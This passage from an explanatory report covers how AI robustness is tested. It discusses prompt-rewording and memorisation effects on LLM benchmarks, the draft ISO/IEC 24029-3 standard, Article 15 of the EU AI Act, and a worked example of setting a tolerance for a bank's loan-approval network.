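The judge can also introduce variation. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them, compared with 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers.

Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and format but did not damage the questions, so their results don't contradict the drops that Romanou and colleagues found with typos. The two studies partly agree, since paraphrases did little harm to most of the models in *Brittlebench*, though GPT-5 was an exception. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models to process, in which case real drivers' rewordings could do more harm.

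An engineer can often tell whether rewording made answers wrong or only changed their format by scoring the saved answers twice. Suppose the assistant answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly and 88 of the reworded ones, but writes 15 of those 88 answers in words, such as "twelve euros". A program that accepts only digits counts 73 correct answers, a drop of 17 points, while a careful judge counts 88, a drop of two. The 17-point drop matters if the company's billing software reads the answers, because it can't process "twelve euros" either, but only the two-point drop matters if drivers read them.

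### Memorised benchmarks

A model may also score lower on altered questions because it has memorised the original answers. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include public test questions and their answers. A memorised answer no longer helps once the numbers in the question change. If memorisation caused the drop, the original score was too high, and the score on the altered questions is the better estimate of the model's ability.

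Długosz and colleagues found this explanation convincing for only two of the eight affected models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. Both did worse on the variants only when prompted in the original style, and larger numbers didn't explain the drop. For the others, the researchers suspect causes such as weak arithmetic or trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. These hypotheses are based on the models' answers, since nobody examined the internal calculations.

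*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) provides a counterexample among newer models. It tests models on the behaviour of 684 short programs, first with the inputs from a public benchmark and then with ten new inputs per program. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.10% on the original inputs and 99.36% on the new ones, so memorised answers can't explain its high score.

Altered benchmarks can leak into training data too. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, which was public before the model's training cutoff. A small drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the model reasons well or that it has seen the variants. The benchmark also changes names and numbers together, so a tester can't tell which change caused an error.

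An engineer can look for memorisation by checking how often the model's wrong answer to an altered question is the correct answer to the original. If the toll is now €5 at each of three stations and the model still answers €12, it may be recalling the old question. New, unpublished questions are a stronger test. If rewording lowers the model's accuracy equally on public and unpublished questions of similar difficulty, memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The toll company can write such questions from its drivers' messages, keeping their typos and phrasing, and ask its billing staff for the correct answers.

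## The draft ISO standard and the European AI Act

In the tests described so far, developers chose the perturbations and the tolerance themselves. ISO is drafting a standard for such tests, and the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) makes robustness a legal requirement for some systems. Under ISO's draft, developers should justify the tolerance they choose, but neither document gives a number for it.

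The draft belongs to the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) gives an overview of test methods, and ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers mathematical proof. The new part, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, dates from December 2025 and covers statistical methods. Voting by ISO members closed on 28 April 2026. The text was still a draft in September, so the final version may differ from the rules described here.

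### Duties at each stage

ISO uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The draft by ISO spreads both over the whole life of a network:

| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document the robustness objectives and metrics; set and justify thresholds | Describe each perturbation, its variability and its intensity |
| Design and development | Describe the data; set thresholds for newly discovered risks | – |
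| Verification and validation | Test perturbations singly where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep test data independent of training data |
| Deployment | – | Check whether new hardware or software changes the results |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and retest with the same thresholds | – |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier tests; document how the network and its domain have changed | Use data that represent current conditions |
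| Retirement | – | Carry out a final assessment for the benefit of later systems |

At the start, developers should work from the top down, deriving perturbations from the conditions of use. For the toll station, they would list weather, light and speed, and work out how each affects a photograph. Later they can also work from the bottom up, starting from real failures. Someone who looks through misclassified photographs might find a perturbation missing from the list, such as a spider's web on the lens.

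Under the draft's one exception, developers who set no thresholds at inception must set them during design and development, taking a baseline measurement of performance into account. They must still do so before the formal assessment, but if they have already tried the same blur informally and seen a drop of 3.6 points, they could set the threshold at four points. An auditor can guard against this by asking for the dated results of earlier trials as well as the dated threshold.

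During verification, developers must compare the result for each part of the domain with that part's threshold. If they treat trucks as a separate part, they will catch a model whose errors under blur are nearly all on trucks. They must also justify how they divide the domain, since a convenient division could hide a weakness.

The rule on combinations fills a gap in the Confiance.ai process, which covers one perturbation at a time. But ISO doesn't define "meaningful". Four perturbations, such as blur, darkness, rain and lost lines, can occur in 11 combinations of two or more. With five severities each, that makes 1,275 tests. At 20 seconds per test, a computer would finish in about seven hours, which is manageable. But the engineer still has to decide which combinations occur in practice and set a threshold for them. With so many tests, some results will also exceed their thresholds by chance.

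Once the network is in operation, the developer retests it on fresh data at intervals that depend on the risk. Measuring a drop in performance requires labels for the fresh data, and these can be slow to obtain. A bank, for example, learns only years later whether a customer has repaid a loan. In the meantime, it can measure the network's stability every month. If the network keeps learning in use, the developer must test each updated version on both the new and the previous data distribution. Otherwise, a network that has adapted to winter photographs might fail when summer returns.

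### Three kinds of dataset

The draft distinguishes three kinds of dataset. For blur at the toll station, they could look like this:

| Dataset | Example |
|---|---|
| Common dataset | Ordinary photographs, which a program then blurs |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs of photographs of the same vehicle, one from a steady camera and one from a shaking camera |
| Set-level contrastive data | One set of photographs from calm days and another from windy days |

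Software blur is cheap and changes nothing else in the picture, but it may not look like real blur. Paired pictures from two cameras contain real blur and show the same vehicle, but the company would have to install a second camera, and the two cameras may differ in angle or exposure. ISO recommends that the two members of a pair differ only in the condition under test.

The calm and windy sets are easy to collect from the archive, but windy days may also be rainier and darker, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to the wind alone. The draft requires only that the tested condition be the "main difference" between the sets. The two sets also contain different vehicles, so the engineer can't pair the photographs and needs more of them for the same margin of error.

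Whichever kind of data developers use, they must document and justify how they obtained it, including the selection criteria and any program that generated or altered the data. If they used software to add blur, this would include the tool and its settings. The normal data in both contrastive kinds must represent the intended domain.

### Measures and verdicts

ISO groups the measures into five families:

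| Family | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance in normal conditions minus performance in abnormal ones | Robust if below the threshold |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases that fail, as in CheckList | Robust if below the threshold |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability of violating a property, estimated for example by multilevel splitting | Robust if below the critical probability |
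| Separability | Estimated size of the smallest perturbation that could change the answer | For comparing models only |
| Curvature | Simplicity of the surface on which the network's outputs lie | For comparing models only |

The choice of family can determine whether a model passes, even when the thresholds are numerically equal. In the earlier blur test, performance dropped by 3.6 points, but 6.4% of the answers changed. With a threshold of 5 for each measure, the model passes the test of performance drop but fails the targeted test of stability. The requirement therefore has to specify both the measure and the threshold.

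ISO requires the result to be lower than the threshold, so a drop of exactly 3.0 points fails its test but passes Awadid and Robert's, which accepts a drop no larger than the tolerance. More importantly, ISO's rules for performance drops and targeted tests, like Awadid and Robert's, use the measured value without a margin of error. This weakness is surprising in a document on statistical methods.

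A separability score makes a poor pass mark because it can overstate how much perturbation a model can withstand. Suppose the score for "car" leads the score for "truck" by a margin m, and each unit of perturbation can shrink this lead by at most L. Then no perturbation smaller than m ÷ L can change the answer. The method ISO cites estimates L from samples. If m is 2 and the estimate of L is 40, the calculated safe distance is 0.05, but if the true L is 80, the safe distance is only 0.025. The estimate can still help an engineer rank two models if the errors for both are similar.

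Some measures in the third family don't give a probability of failure, so an engineer can't compare them with a critical probability, as the family's verdict rule requires. One is Shannon entropy, which is low when a network is confident. A network that answers "car" with 99% confidence for every photograph has an entropy of 0.08 bits, close to the minimum of zero, yet it gets every truck wrong. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which disturbs the network instead of the input by switching off random parts of it and measuring how much the answer varies.

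### What Article 15 requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its robustness requirement, Article 15, applies to high-risk systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices and machinery, and systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit. A bank's program for assessing loan applicants is high-risk, but a program that only sorts vehicles for billing probably isn't.

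AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from the Spanish authority that supervises AI, reprints the article. The article's first paragraph requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life cycle. The fourth requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. If a system keeps learning, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The fifth paragraph covers deliberate manipulation, including adversarial examples.

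Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act covers unintentional causes of failure under robustness and intentional ones under cybersecurity. The draft ISO standard covers both under robustness. A provider who follows the draft will therefore need to re-sort its test results for the Act, with noise and blur under Article 15(4) on robustness and AutoAttack under Article 15(5) on cybersecurity.

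The EU has postponed these duties with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### The missing European standard

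The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An ISO standard does not create the presumption by itself.

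The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts.

AESIA's guide, revised in December 2025, names prEN 18229-2 as the future standard for accuracy and robustness, but this now appears to be out of date. An early entry in German standards institute DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* matches AESIA's description. A later DIN entry keeps the old title, but its summary describes a document about transparency, with a draft edition due in January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has "Transparency" in the title. Separate projects for accuracy and robustness, which DIN lists as Parts 4 and 5, began on 4 August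 2026.

Engineers should now look for prEN 18229-5, whose entry gives no summary and no date for a draft. A finished robustness standard therefore seems unlikely by the end of 2026. The time left before December 2027 is also short, because the draft still has to go through consultation, a vote and the Commission's review.

Related standards are further along. According to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity standard went out for consultation in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It covers adversarial examples, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* says it provides objective criteria for decisions about technical solutions. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also reached consultation in May. Voting on the quality management standard closed in June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. A provider can use these drafts to prepare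 the related paperwork while the robustness standard is still missing.

### AESIA's interim guidance

AESIA wrote its guide for companies in a Spanish pilot scheme. It is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus. The guide sets out six steps:

1. Set robustness requirements and metrics.
2. Plan the experiments.
3. Run them and record the data and outputs.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics.
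5. Interpret them, including how they change over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if it isn't, return to an earlier step.

In the last step, a team may return to add requirements, improve its data or redesign the experiment. If it redesigns the experiment until the model passes, the pass is little evidence of robustness, so the team should record every attempt. In one of AESIA's examples, a company developing a system for deciding on promotions stores all its experiments alongside the versions of its model.

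Another example concerns a program that detects false reports, where the worst error is to dismiss a true one. The testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words in each at random, and check how the program's answers change. Replacing "not" may reverse the meaning, and random replacements also produce sentences that nobody would write. Typos and paraphrases would be more realistic. The example specifies the strength of the perturbation but not how many changed answers are acceptable. In the promotion example, the design team sets the thresholds, and AESIA doesn't give their values.

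AESIA also wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both local robustness, around individual inputs, and global robustness, which it defines as a guarantee over all possible inputs. Taken literally, global robustness can't be verified for most large networks, since it is difficult to prove robustness even in small regions around single images. AESIA also says that verification should reflect the state of the art for the type of model, which presumably allows for this limitation.

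### How much robustness is enough?

Nolte and colleagues see a tension between "appropriate" in the first paragraph of Article 15 and "as resilient as possible" in the fourth. They resolve it by treating the first as a general principle that the fourth makes specific, so an appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. They add that other articles limit this duty, which would otherwise be endless because a bank could always ask one more employee to check each applicant's income. Under those articles, providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against one another, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They must also revisit the result regularly. Two careful providers could do all this and still arrive at different tolerances, such as 1% and 5%.

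The choice of metric is also open. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, so a provider could pick the metric that gives the best result. "Consistent" performance is also undefined. One could measure it by the variance of a metric over time, but the Act sets no limit on that variance.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, direct the same criticism at the standards. They argue that general standards leave providers too much to interpret, which can lead to arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. In its request, however, the Commission expected standards to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues, writing before ISO's draft of December 2025, doubted that it would be specific enough, and they were largely right. The draft offers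 a range of methods, but it covers only neural networks and bases every threshold on the task, the context and "good practices" that it doesn't list.

No committee could set one numerical tolerance for every system, because the right tolerance depends on the use. AESIA likewise says that robustness cannot be separated from the application and its purpose. Tamponi and colleagues agree, and support the point with two studies of medical images. One tested a classifier for kidney cancer with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured performance before and after the inputs changed, but a tolerance for one test would be meaningless for the other.

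The dispute is therefore more about who should set tolerances, and how, than about whether they should vary. Because tolerances depend on use, there is good reason not to put a number in the Act, but a standard should still include a method for deriving one.

### Would the proposed remedies produce a number?

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and its staff sometimes mistype an applicant's income. The developer needs to know what share of such errors may turn an approval into a refusal.

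Nolte and colleagues ask for Commission guidelines and technical standards that explain how to choose metrics and measure consistency. These would help the developer decide whether to count changed decisions, but not how many to allow.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards supplemented by standards for each domain, a catalogue of perturbations, and an online collection of recommended methods, benchmarks and experiences. The developer could use the catalogue as a reminder to test missing entries as well as typing errors. A collection of other banks' thresholds would be a starting point, but banks might prefer to publish lenient ones. Only a standard for credit systems could set the threshold directly, and only if its committee agreed on one.

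The proposal also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision in real or nearly real conditions. A sandbox could show how often staff mistype incomes and what happens to the applicants, which the developer needs to know to work out a tolerance.

The most directly helpful source is *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), which describes the audit method of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. The method requires a statistical definition of the application domain, a minimum performance level based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The bank could apply it as follows. It receives 20,000 applications a year, and past corrections show that 2% of them, or 400, contain a mistyped income. Its management decides that at most ten applicants a year may be refused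 because of such an error. The tolerance is then 10 ÷ 400, or 2.5%.

The developer takes 1,000 new applications, puts a realistic typing error into each, and finds that 20 approvals become refusals. The measured rate is 2.0%, so the network passes ISO's rule for targeted tests. But the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%, or 12 applicants a year, so the network fails a statistical test that requires this bound to be below 2.5%. At the same failure rate, the developer would need to test about 3,000 applications for the network to pass.

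The number this method produces depends on someone's decision that ten wrongly refused applicants a year are acceptable. That decision is still a judgement about harm, as it should be, but customers' representatives and supervisors can debate ten refused applicants far more easily than a 2.5% threshold in a test report.

### From the test to the conformity file

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. If the developer repeats the test with 3,000 applications and the network passes, the test contributes to several documents:

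| Document | Contribution of the test |
|---|---|
| Risk management file (Article 9) | The risk of a refusal caused by a typing error, the reasoning behind the 2.5%, and the risk that remains |
| Data records (Article 10) | The source of the 3,000 applications and the rules for inserting errors |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The version of the network, the date of the threshold, all answers, the results and the verdict |
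| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The errors that the test covered and the entries that staff should check |
| Monitoring plan | The dates of later tests, which use new applications and the same threshold |

Even so, the provider can't conclude from this test that the system complies. The test covered only one kind of error. A missing entry for years in the current job might change far more decisions, especially if the income is also mistyped, and ISO's draft would require testing that combination if it is meaningful. The rate could also be much higher for one group, such as self-employed applicants, than it is overall. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act's documentation rules call for accuracy figures for specific groups of people as well as for the whole system.

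The test measured only stability, so the bank needs separate evidence of accuracy. The cybersecurity tests deal with applicants who deliberately overstate their income. The Act also requires human oversight and record keeping, which no perturbation test addresses.

The Act also regulates the whole system, while the developer tested only the network. Suppose the bank's entry form cuts off the last digit of any income above €99,999. The test would miss this fault because the developer inserted errors directly into the network's input. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and combine the results into an assessment of the system. For the bank, also typing a sample of applications into the real form would be safer, because faults can arise where two components meet.

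A network that fails the test doesn't necessarily make the system unlawful either. Article 15 requires organisational measures alongside technical ones, and under ISO's draft, an organisation can achieve robustness by handing difficult cases to a person. The bank could have an employee compare the income with the applicant's payslip before every refusal. The developer would then test the whole procedure by giving employees mistyped applications and counting how many wrong refusals still reach the applicant.
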